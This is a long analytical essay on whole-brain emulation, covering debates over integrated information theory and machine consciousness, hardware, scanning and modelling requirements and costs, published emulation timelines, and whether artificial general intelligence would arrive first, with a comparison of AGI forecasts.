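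IIT's defenders can accept the surgery, because separate chips wired together like neurons might have the same causal structure as the brain. They would object to the next step, in which one computer takes over the work of all the chips. Chalmers considered a similar step in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he imagined tiny demons doing the neurons' work and then merging, a few at a time, until a single demon did everything. He thought the experience would stay the same because the organisation would. According to IIT, merging the chips would at some point break up the complex and end the experience.

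The theory's supporters also have an answer to the claim that experience couldn't vanish suddenly. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres joining the two halves of the brain gradually became less effective, one mind would at some point abruptly become two, after a minimal change in the signals. They have more difficulty explaining how a clear-thinking person could lose all experience and go on sincerely describing it. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that what a system does doesn't determine what it is, and concludes that functional criteria alone can't settle whether it is conscious. This is consistent, but it means that people could be completely wrong about their own experience.

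### The unfolding argument

*The unfolding argument* (Doerig et al., 2019) questions whether IIT can be tested. Brains are full of loops, in which a neuron's signals eventually return to affect it. But for any limited period, a network without loops can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. It contains a copy of the whole original network for each time step, and each copy sends signals only to the next. A network of four units running for 100 steps becomes a chain of 400 units. A human brain running in steps of a tenth of a millisecond would need about 10^15 units for each second of activity. Nobody will build one, but the argument requires only that it could exist.

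In the unfolded network, later units never affect earlier ones, so its integrated information is zero. But both networks would give the same answers if asked what they were experiencing. Doerig and colleagues say that if such reports are good evidence of consciousness, the unfolded network is conscious and IIT is false. If they aren't good evidence, Doerig and colleagues say, experimenters lack the evidence they need to test the theory on people.

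IIT's defenders reply that the theory starts from each person's direct knowledge that their own experience exists and what it is like, not from reports. Marshall and colleagues propose testing the theory first on healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts, and only then applying it to other systems. Researchers can trust a person's report because that person's brain resembles their own. That reason doesn't extend to an unfolded network, so its reports can't refute the theory.

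This reply seems to save IIT from refutation, but it also means that nothing an emulation did or said could count against IIT's conclusion about whether it was conscious. Functionalists have a similar difficulty, because an emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not functionalism was true. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that many theories, including some based on function and some based on causal structure, fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial.

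### Simulation and duplication

Long before IIT existed, the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine needs internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's to have a mind, and that simulating a brain doesn't provide them. He didn't explain how to tell which powers matter.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* tries to make the distinction precise. A simulation only has to match the mathematics of a model. A duplicate must also have the physical properties the model describes and change through the same causal processes. Suppose students put candles on a chessboard to represent a forest, and light and remove them according to the rules of the paper's forest-fire model. The flames are real, but the students have to spread them. If the students use closely spaced matches instead, each match lights the next, and the board duplicates the fire as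 far as the model describes it.

The paper applies this standard to Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 model and concludes that a duplicate brain would need, among other things, spikes driven by the movement of ions and synapses that respond to dopamine. Researchers have built separate devices with some of these features, but no neuromorphic computer comes close to having them all.

Duplicating only the brain's computations is easier. Any physical quantity can then represent a neuron's activity if it changes in proportion to that activity, but the parts that represent connected neurons must affect each other directly. Ordinary digital memory meets neither condition. A 32-bit number is a pattern of charges on 32 capacitors, and doubling the number doesn't double any of the voltages. The capacitors that represent two connected neurons are also in no closer contact than those that represent unconnected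 ones. Digital neuromorphic chips have the same problems because they also store neurons and synapses as numbers. The best candidates are analogue chips with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor's resistance can represent the strength of a synapse, and the paper concludes that such chips could duplicate small and simple neural networks.

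The paper doesn't claim that duplicating a computation produces consciousness. One of its examples of a successful duplicate is a teaching model of a neural network built from wooden levers, strings and pulleys. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires duplication therefore still has to say which properties must be duplicated. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth discusses the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. If that view is correct, no arrangement of silicon would be suitable, and a conscious emulation would need a new physical basis.

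### Survival and work

For someone who hopes to survive as an upload, whether the hardware can support consciousness matters more than how well it performs. If IIT is right and the emulation runs on a conventional computer, the person's family could talk to a perfect imitation, but the person would experience nothing. Koch called such a machine "the ultimate deepfake". The upload's assurances wouldn't settle the question, because it would say it was conscious either way. If scanning destroys the brain, the decision is also irreversible.

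People who want to be emulated could reduce the risk that their emulation won't be conscious by having the scan stored until there is hardware they trust, because the data don't depend on the machine that runs them. But if only a living brain can be conscious, waiting for better silicon won't help. Whether a conscious emulation would be the same person as the original is a separate philosophical question that the choice of chip can't settle.

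Someone who wants an emulation only for its work can use whatever hardware is cheapest. A drug company testing treatments on an emulated brain needs it to respond accurately, and an employer needs it to solve problems. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) agree that an emulation on a conventional computer could do both. If they are also right that it would not be conscious, conventional hardware has a moral advantage, because nobody would suffer in the experiments or resent the work.

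If functionalism is right instead, each of those emulations is a conscious person. Marshall and colleagues reject functionalism but warn that wrongly denying consciousness to machines could create "a new class of sentient slaves". An employer who relied on IIT to conclude that emulated workers are not conscious could not confirm the theory by testing them.

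## Whether hardware would set the date of the first emulation

The first emulation can't run until its scan, its model and its machine are all ready, so its date is the latest of the three:

date of first emulation = max(S, M, H)

The first emulation can run only when scanning, modelling and hardware are all good enough. Suppose that scanning is ready in 2050, modelling in 2060 and conventional hardware in 2035. The first emulation then runs in 2060. If conventional hardware turns out to be unsuitable and a new design takes until 2050, the hardware is 15 years late but the emulation still runs in 2060. If the new design takes until 2070, the hardware is 35 years late and the emulation runs in 2070, ten years late.

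Nobody knows when scanning, modelling and hardware will each be ready. If the three were independent, the chance of an emulation by a given year would be the product of the chances that each is ready by then. Suppose that by 2050 scanning has a 40% chance of being ready, modelling 30% and hardware 95%. The chance of an emulation would then be about 11%, and making the hardware certain would raise it only to 12%. If hardware had only a 50% chance, the result would fall to 6%.

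Better hardware would also speed up the other two, because researchers need computers to trace neurons in a scan and to test their models. Checking that an emulated brain learns properly over a week would take 19 years if the emulation ran a thousand times slower than real time. But researchers could do much of this testing on emulated mouse brains, which need about a thousandth as much computing as human ones.

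### A machine for one human emulation

Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that simulating a human brain made of the simplest neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs. The memory estimate in the 2025 report gives a similar number. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the model would need 1 to 3 petabytes, which would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, the 80-gigabyte GPUs in the first Colossus cluster.

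The table compares this with the number of H100s needed for the arithmetic and gives the cost per hour at a rental price of $2 per GPU.

| What determines the size of the machine | H100s | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Storing 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| Arithmetic, updating synapses only when a spike arrives | 7,500 | $15,000 |
| Arithmetic, updating every synapse at every step | 150,000 | $300,000 |

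The arithmetic rows are based on 67 trillion operations per second for each H100, its single-precision speed without its matrix units. Those units supply most of the first Colossus's 10^20 operations per second but help little with delivering spikes. Without them, the 100,000 GPUs together perform about 7 × 10^18 operations per second, slightly less than the 10^19 that a time-driven simulation of a human brain needs. An event-driven program avoids this shortfall, and memory then determines how many GPUs the emulation needs.

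A machine in the middle of the memory range, with 25,000 H100s, would cost $50,000 an hour, or about $440 million a year. If memory traffic matched the earlier estimate for five-compartment neurons, the machine would run at about half the brain's speed unless the program advanced each neuron several steps at a time.

Running the emulation more slowly wouldn't reduce the number of GPUs needed, because their memory would still have to hold every synapse. At a tenth of real time, an hour of brain time on the same machine would cost $500,000.

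A slow emulation would save money only if it used cheaper memory. Manufacturers already sell ordinary servers with 2 terabytes of main memory, and 1,200 of them could hold the 2.4-petabyte model whose synapses learn. If each server could read 500 gigabytes per second, the emulation would run roughly 300 times slower than real time. An hour's conversation would take twelve and a half days, which is too slow for work but fast enough to show that the emulation remembers its childhood.

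If spiking network models are detailed enough for emulation, suitable hardware already exists. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* reported a simulation of 6 billion neurons, covering more than a third of the area of a human cortex. It predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s could run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. Feng and colleagues ran a network of that size on an exascale computer in 2026, although its neurons were simple.

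A more detailed model could delay the hardware date by decades. If an emulation has to include the cell's metabolism, at 10^25 operations per second, it needs about 1.4 million times the arithmetic speed of the first Colossus. At the growth rates given earlier, a machine with the same number of chips could run it in about 26 years if arithmetic were the limit, and in about 60 years if memory bandwidth were. Hardware could then be the last requirement to be met. But a scan for such a model would have to record far more molecules, and somebody would have to work out what they all do, so S and M would be later too.

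### How long a purpose-built machine would take

The best precedent for a purpose-built machine is Anton, a series of computers that D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, designed to simulate the motion of molecules. David Shaw, its founder, turned to full-time research in 2001, and the first Anton was running in 2008. Successors followed in 2014 and 2021, so each generation took six or seven years. The engineers designed custom chips with circuits that compute the forces between atoms, had them made in existing factories, and linked them with a custom network. The first machine ran its simulations about a hundred times faster than general-purpose computers.

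A university may take longer. Manchester began building SpiNNaker in 2006 and reached a million cores in 2018.

If scanning and modelling are more than about twelve years away, engineers could therefore wait before starting on a special machine and still finish in time. But to design it, they have to know what it will calculate. Anton's designers started from equations that chemists had used for decades, whereas neuroscientists don't have an agreed set of equations for a brain that learns. A chip with today's neuron models fixed in its circuits might therefore be useless for the eventual emulation. Programmable cores, such as those in Loihi 2 or Graphcore's IPUs, reduce this risk.

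If modelling comes last, a fully specialised chip may arrive six or seven years after the model is ready. This wouldn't delay the first emulation if a conventional machine could run the same model slowly in the meantime.

A new physical basis for computing takes much longer to develop. The engineer Leon Chua described the memristor in 1971, and Hewlett-Packard announced a working one in 2008, but nobody has yet built a large general-purpose computer from memristors. Physicists proposed quantum computers in the early 1980s, and more than forty years later engineers are still working towards large machines that correct their own errors. If emulation depended on a technology at an earlier stage than these, hardware could easily be the last requirement to be met. But there is little reason, as discussed in earlier sections, to think that reproducing a brain's behaviour depends on such a technology.

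Hardware is a greater concern for anyone who accepts integrated information theory and wants a conscious emulation. It might be possible to build a separate silicon circuit for every neuron and synapse, but existing analogue chips would first have to become far smaller.

### Scanning the brain

Researchers make a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring, after the animal has died. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

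| Brain | Mapped in synaptic detail | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Several complete brains | $100 per neuron, or $14 million per brain |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions for the first whole brain |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | $100 billion for the first whole brain |

The whole-brain costs for mouse and human are Schons's estimates. He assumes software will soon do nearly all the proofreading and gets the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by a thousand at current prices. Later human scans would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

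Proofreading is unfinished even for the small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have fully proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

Estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly. According to Schons, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about five years because of three advances.

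Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until the sample is about twenty times wider. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve the synapses, and fluorescent dyes can show which proteins they contain, which electron microscopes mostly can't. The research organisation E11 Bio has added protein "barcodes" that make neurons light up in different colours, so software can tell them apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about eighty.

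This is still far from enough for a human brain. PATHFINDER processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that is an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours, or 3,700 working years, and a human brain 18 billion hours. Prospects differ between imaging methods, but *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* similarly concludes that mouse connectomes are coming within reach and a human one is a more distant goal. It suggests X-ray imaging or a very large number of microscopes as ways to get there.

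Storing the images is also a hardware problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain scanned at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. The best compression they report, 128-fold, would reduce this to around 20 exabytes, still thousands of times more than the emulation itself would need. Technicians could delete the images once the software had traced them, but nobody could then go back to check a detail that later turned out to matter.

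### Turning the scan into working neurons

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues call existing models "severely data-constrained" and consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. The fruit fly supports their view. Its wiring is known and a simulation of its brain fits on one GPU, but no model yet reproduces everything a fly does.

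The most direct way to find the missing values is to record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until its activity matches the recording. Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the neurons in *C. elegans*. They usually last minutes or hours and are too slow to catch every spike.

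Optical methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 20 times per second. Schons's target is 200 measurements per second, and recording all 70 million of a mouse's neurons at that rate would produce 700 times as much data as current methods do. Recording a whole human brain at the same rate would produce 860,000 times as much as current mouse recordings.

Light scatters in brain tissue, so even the deepest-reaching microscopes can image little more than a millimetre below the surface. Faster electronics won't change this, and brighter lasers heat the tissue. In 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* extrapolated from past progress that recording every neuron in a mouse brain would become possible in 20 to 100 years.

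Recordings alone may not be enough either, because quite different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to stimulate particular neurons and watch how others respond.

For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers would work out the relationship in small animals, where they can measure the behaviour as well as the structure and molecules, and then apply it to a scan of a larger brain. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. A synapse's size reliably predicted its strength.

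Whole-brain data of this kind are only starting to appear. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish. Schons reports that the project took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million, but he expects the next ones to cost much less.

#### The rules of learning

Plasticity may be the hardest part of the model. To learn how synapses change over hours or days, a researcher would ideally examine the same synapses repeatedly and in full detail in a living animal. Electron microscopy shows synapses in full detail, but only once, because the animal has to be killed. Electrodes can measure the same synapse repeatedly, but only a few synapses at a time and usually under artificial conditions.

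Testing a learning rule is difficult for the same reason. If scanning kills a mouse, researchers can't compare what the emulation learns over the following week with what the mouse would have learned. They can only check whether the emulation learns as similar mice do. This check would detect a rule that makes every emulated mouse forgetful, but it might miss one that slowly changes an individual's character.

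An emulation without long-term learning could come sooner, because it needs only the current synapse strengths and the rules for passing signals. M therefore depends on what people count as an emulation, and emulations meeting the two standards could arrive many years apart.

### Published dates

Jun Igarashi works at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, and helped simulate the mouse cortex on it. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), he extrapolated progress in supercomputers and in classifying cells, mapping connections and recording activity. He wrote that human whole-brain simulation had not been achieved by 2024 because both computing power and data were insufficient.

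*What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, asked when somebody would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The table gives the median year by which respondents were 50% confident of each.

| Source | What it dates | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igarashi | A simulation of the whole brain at the level of cells | Around 2034 | Probably later than 2044 |
| Schons | A convincing but generic emulation | 2030s | Late 2040s |
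| *What are memories made of?* | An emulation of at least one individual | 2065 | 2125 |

The survey's date for human emulation is approximate because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. They were also very unsure, with a median year of 2075 for 10% confidence and 2200 for 90% confidence.

Schons himself considers his dates optimistic. They depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he thinks could happen within three to eight years and would probably cost about $100 million. Emulating a mouse brain would then cost about $1 billion, and a human brain tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to almost 2100.

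His estimate is also for a generic brain model rather than an upload. He expects the first models to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Such a model isn't a whole-brain emulation in the sense used here, and a copy of one individual would come later.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which summarises a survey of experts on digital minds, lists computing resources and hardware alongside scanning as constraints on emulation. But Schons's cost estimates suggest that scanning is the larger constraint. Renting 25,000 H100s for a year would cost less than 5% of the budget of even a $10 billion project, and the price will probably fall a lot by the 2040s.

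If a model of neurons and synapses is detailed enough for emulation, scanning or modelling will very probably be the last requirement to be met. A new kind of computer might then make emulation cheaper without making the first emulation happen sooner.

### Why the order matters

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap treats scanning, modelling and computing as separate developments that may mature at different times. The order in which they mature affects both when the first emulation appears and how many emulations people can run at the start.

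If hardware were the last requirement to be met, the scan and the model would already exist, and somebody would run the first emulation as soon as the largest machine in the world could barely manage it. It would be slow, and there would be only one. If the cost then fell tenfold per decade, roughly the rate at which memory bandwidth has grown, an emulation that cost $50,000 an hour at first would still cost $5,000 an hour ten years later. Governments and employers would have decades to anticipate the effects of cheaper emulations.

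If hardware has been ready for a long time, the start is much more abrupt. Suppose a machine costing $50,000 an hour could have run an emulation in 2026, but the scan or the model isn't ready until 2056. At the same rate of improvement, the cost would have fallen to $50 an hour by then, comparable to a skilled worker's wage. The $440 million that would have rented one emulation for a year in 2026 would rent a thousand in 2056. The emulations could also run faster than people, though the time spikes take to cross the machine would probably limit them to tens of times real time.

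In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about human-level AI. The longer the software lags behind the hardware, the more copies people can run when it works, and the faster those copies can think.

The effects would differ, however, depending on whether scanning or modelling was the last technology to mature. If it was scanning, emulating each new person would require a long and expensive scan, while running another copy of someone already scanned would require only computer time, so there would be many copies of very few people. The economist Robin Hanson expects something like this in *The Age of Em* (2016), where most emulations are copies of the few hundred people best at the available work, although his reason is competition between workers rather than the price of scans.

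If modelling comes last, laboratories may already have scans of many people in storage. A single discovery, such as the correct rule for long-term plasticity, could make all of them usable at once, and anyone with the scans, the program and enough computers could run them. Hanson has argued that change would be most sudden in this case and most gradual if computing power were in short supply.

There would probably still be some warning, because researchers would almost certainly try the model on flies and mice first. A human scan at anything like today's prices would also need a huge facility and years of work, which would be hard to keep secret.

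## Whether artificial general intelligence would come first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. It would have many of the economic effects of cheap emulations, and building it would not require scanning a brain. AI developers can also replace an algorithm that runs badly on their computers, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the wiring of a particular brain, however badly that wiring suits the computer.

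### Algorithms that suit the machine

The matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training suit GPUs extremely well. Suppose that one layer of a network links 10,000 units to 10,000 others, so it has 100 million connection strengths, or weights. The program passes 1,000 training examples through the layer together, and each example takes one multiplication and one addition per weight:

2 × 10^8 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^11 operations

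With 16-bit numbers, the GPU moves 200 million bytes of weights and about 40 million bytes of inputs and outputs. It does more than 800 operations for each byte moved. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so memory doesn't slow it down.

The three models of brain tissue that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed did less than 0.3 operations per byte. Training an AI model does far more because the GPU fetches a weight once and uses it for a thousand examples. An emulation has only one brain to run, and each spike uses a synapse once. Running a thousand copies of the same brain side by side would allow similar reuse only briefly, because the copies would soon fire different neurons and their synapses would change in different ways.

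AI companies also face the memory wall. When a model writes a reply for a single user, it must fetch all its weights for every word or part of a word, and it does only about one operation per byte fetched. Companies avoid most of this waste by processing many users' requests together.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices to train networks with many layers, even though researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. Engineers built special machines, many of them for a rival, logic-based approach to AI, but too few people bought them. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on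 GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chip designers have since adapted their products to neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, argues that researchers can steer hardware design as well as adapt to it, partly by creating a market. Emulation researchers have hardly any market to offer. Hooker puts the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million, and the time at two to three years. AI companies, which together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, can easily afford that. Funding for brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions a year, so one chip could use up several years of it.

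If emulation needs a new kind of chip, uploads have to wait for it, but AGI doesn't. This holds only if some algorithm good enough for AGI runs well on the chips AI developers already have.

### Whether AGI might need brain-like hardware too

Hooker's history also suggests that researchers may be neglecting something better now because GPUs can't run it well, just as they neglected neural networks for decades partly because their processors couldn't train them. Her example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Chips are now so well suited to transformers that developers may overlook alternatives that would be better in the long run.

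If conventional hardware can run a whole-brain emulation, it can also support AGI, because a GPU cluster that ran a faithful emulation of a scientist could do a scientist's work. People who suspect that intelligence itself depends on brain-like hardware, and that AGI would therefore have to wait for new machines too, could then be right only about efficiency or about which algorithms researchers are likely to discover.

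By late 2026, AI systems on conventional hardware could already compete with strong human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions were about events that hadn't happened yet, so the systems couldn't have memorised the answers.

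METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This is evidence against the view that ideas suited to GPUs have run out, because it means developers were finding better methods for the same kind of machine.

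Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That figure is weaker evidence, since it comes from informal polls and interviews, and human researchers still controlled the work.

#### What the brain still does better

Energy use is the most obvious difference. Hooker compared the brain's consumption to an electric shaver's and thought that scaling neural networks up to human intelligence might be prohibitively expensive. Large models do use far more power than a brain, but the electricity is fairly cheap. If one copy of a large model runs on 16 H100s drawing 700 watts each, it uses about 11 kilowatts, roughly 560 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1.10 an hour, and the same GPUs can serve many users.

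Training widens the gap in energy use. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training a model for three months on 100,000 H100s would take about 150 million kilowatt-hours for the GPUs alone, as much as 43,000 such brains use. The electricity would cost about $15 million, not counting cooling, and the company would pay for it only once because it can copy the trained model.

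People also learn from far fewer examples. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million words by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, roughly 50,000 times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair, because a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The number of examples needed depends on the learning algorithm, so a GPU and a neuromorphic chip that run the same algorithm need the same number.

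Continual learning is a more serious gap. Hooker pointed out in 2020 that neural networks trained on new material often lose what they learned before, whereas people keep and refine their skills throughout life. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AGI still needed continual learning, better memory and more reliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

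GPUs can change a network's weights at any time, as they do throughout training, but nobody has an algorithm that makes these changes without damaging what the network has already learned. Hardware could be indirectly responsible for this gap if the right algorithm runs so badly on GPUs that researchers never test it properly.

Unsuitable hardware was more likely to hold back a good algorithm when computers were small. An algorithm that ran at only 1% of the speed the first Colossus can reach without its matrix units would still get about 70 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for matching a brain's abilities. Training would take much more computing power, but researchers could test the idea on a small scale. If it worked, somebody would pay for a suitable chip, and AGI might be delayed by a few years. The delay would be longer only if the algorithm needed a new physical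 basis for computing. Hooker gives 10 to 20 years as the lead time for hardware made of new materials.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described a kind of brain-like hardware that would suit AI much better than it would suit uploads. In a digital computer, the program is separate from the machine. Every chip of the same type gives the same results, so a company can load the same weights into a million chips, and the weights survive if one chip breaks. This takes more energy, because engineers have to drive each transistor hard enough to act as an exact switch.

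Hinton proposed in 2022 that engineers give up the separation between software and hardware. An analogue chip can multiply by letting a voltage drive a current through a resistance, which takes very little energy. No two such circuits are quite alike, but a learning algorithm can adjust each chip's weights until the chip gives good answers. Those weights are useless on any other chip. Hinton called this mortal computation because, in a phrase quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), "it dies with the hardware".

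Some researchers think AGI may require it. *Mortal Computation* (2023) suggests that it "may be necessary", which is a cautious claim, and bases much of its case on energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) is more measured. It expects large savings in power and cost from such hardware, but acknowledges that the brain-inspired learning rules it would use don't necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital machines. (Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed.)

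Mortal hardware also has a large disadvantage for AI companies, which would have to train every machine separately or have one machine teach another. Hinton himself later argued that digital systems may be the better form of intelligence, because many copies of a system can each learn different things and share what they learn.

Mortal chips are a greater disadvantage for emulation than for AI. An emulation starts as a list of values measured in somebody's brain, and engineers can't simply copy that list onto a mortal chip, because the same value has a slightly different effect in each circuit. AI developers can let training absorb those differences, but emulation engineers would have to measure and correct them for 100 trillion synapses. Once the emulation had learned something new, its memories would depend on that one machine, much as a person's memories depend on their brain, and moving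 them to another machine would require a new set of measurements.

### Whether work on emulation would bring AGI sooner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, gave another reason to expect AGI before emulation. Scientists who study the brain closely enough to emulate it will probably discover some of its methods in the process. AI developers could copy a learning rule or the general layout of the cortex without waiting for a complete scan, and fill the gaps with their own inventions. Bostrom called the result neuromorphic AI, though it need not run on neuromorphic chips. He worried that it could be especially unsafe, because developers might copy mechanisms they only partly understood, and those mechanisms wouldn't bring human motives with them.

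Brain-like chips could have the same effect. Any company that developed them for emulation would look for other customers, most obviously AI companies.

How much this matters depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from brains. The idea of a neural network came from biology, and so did the convolutional networks that read images. Backpropagation, transformers and most later advances owe little to it. One rough estimate from 2026 supposes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million spent on emulation would be 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

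0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.002

This brings AGI forward by an average of less than a day (about 0.2% of a year). Both inputs are guesses, and an average doesn't show the case that worried Bostrom, in which AI research stalls because it lacks one idea and brain research supplies it. But that case requires progress with current methods to stall, and in late 2026 it was speeding up.

People who want emulation for the sake of safety reply that much of the work is building microscopes, staining tissue and tracing neurons, which teaches AI developers very little about intelligence. They also argue that if AGI is coming anyway, bringing it forward by a day would do little harm. They add that an emulation of a decent person would start with human values, so copies of trusted researchers could help make later AI systems safe.

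Bostrom found it unclear whether developing emulations first would lower the total risk. He accepted that they might make the arrival of advanced AI less dangerous, but people would have to survive two upheavals, first the arrival of emulations and later that of AI. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might also be a poor choice for work that depends on trust, because its judgement and character could change, as a person's can under drugs that slightly alter the brain's chemistry.

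Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped that emulation could reduce the risks of AI. He writes that he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's uses in science and medicine. The safety argument is strongest if governments halt advanced AI for many years while emulation research continues.

### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, publishes some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Among recent forecasts, the most distant dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute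 surveyed the panel in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Presumably the same |
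| Hassabis, reported by Tom's Guide | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in non-physical work | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Differing definitions of AGI explain some of the spread. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out that the panel's AGI must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction was right. Hassabis has suggested a test that is harder in a different way, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it works out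 general relativity (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

But the forecasters also disagree about matters of fact. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's study influenced them more than anything else. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would accelerate progress by November as much as they infer from that study. Such a large change based on one study would be easier to accept if outsiders could examine the study's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

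In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario implies.

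The slow forecasts have a poor recent record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders overestimated it, by a small amount. Superforecasters have also moved their dates before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a group of 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, under a definition that didn't even require AI to carry out long projects. A date between the fast and slow forecasts seems more likely than either extreme, and it is probably nearer the fast ones.

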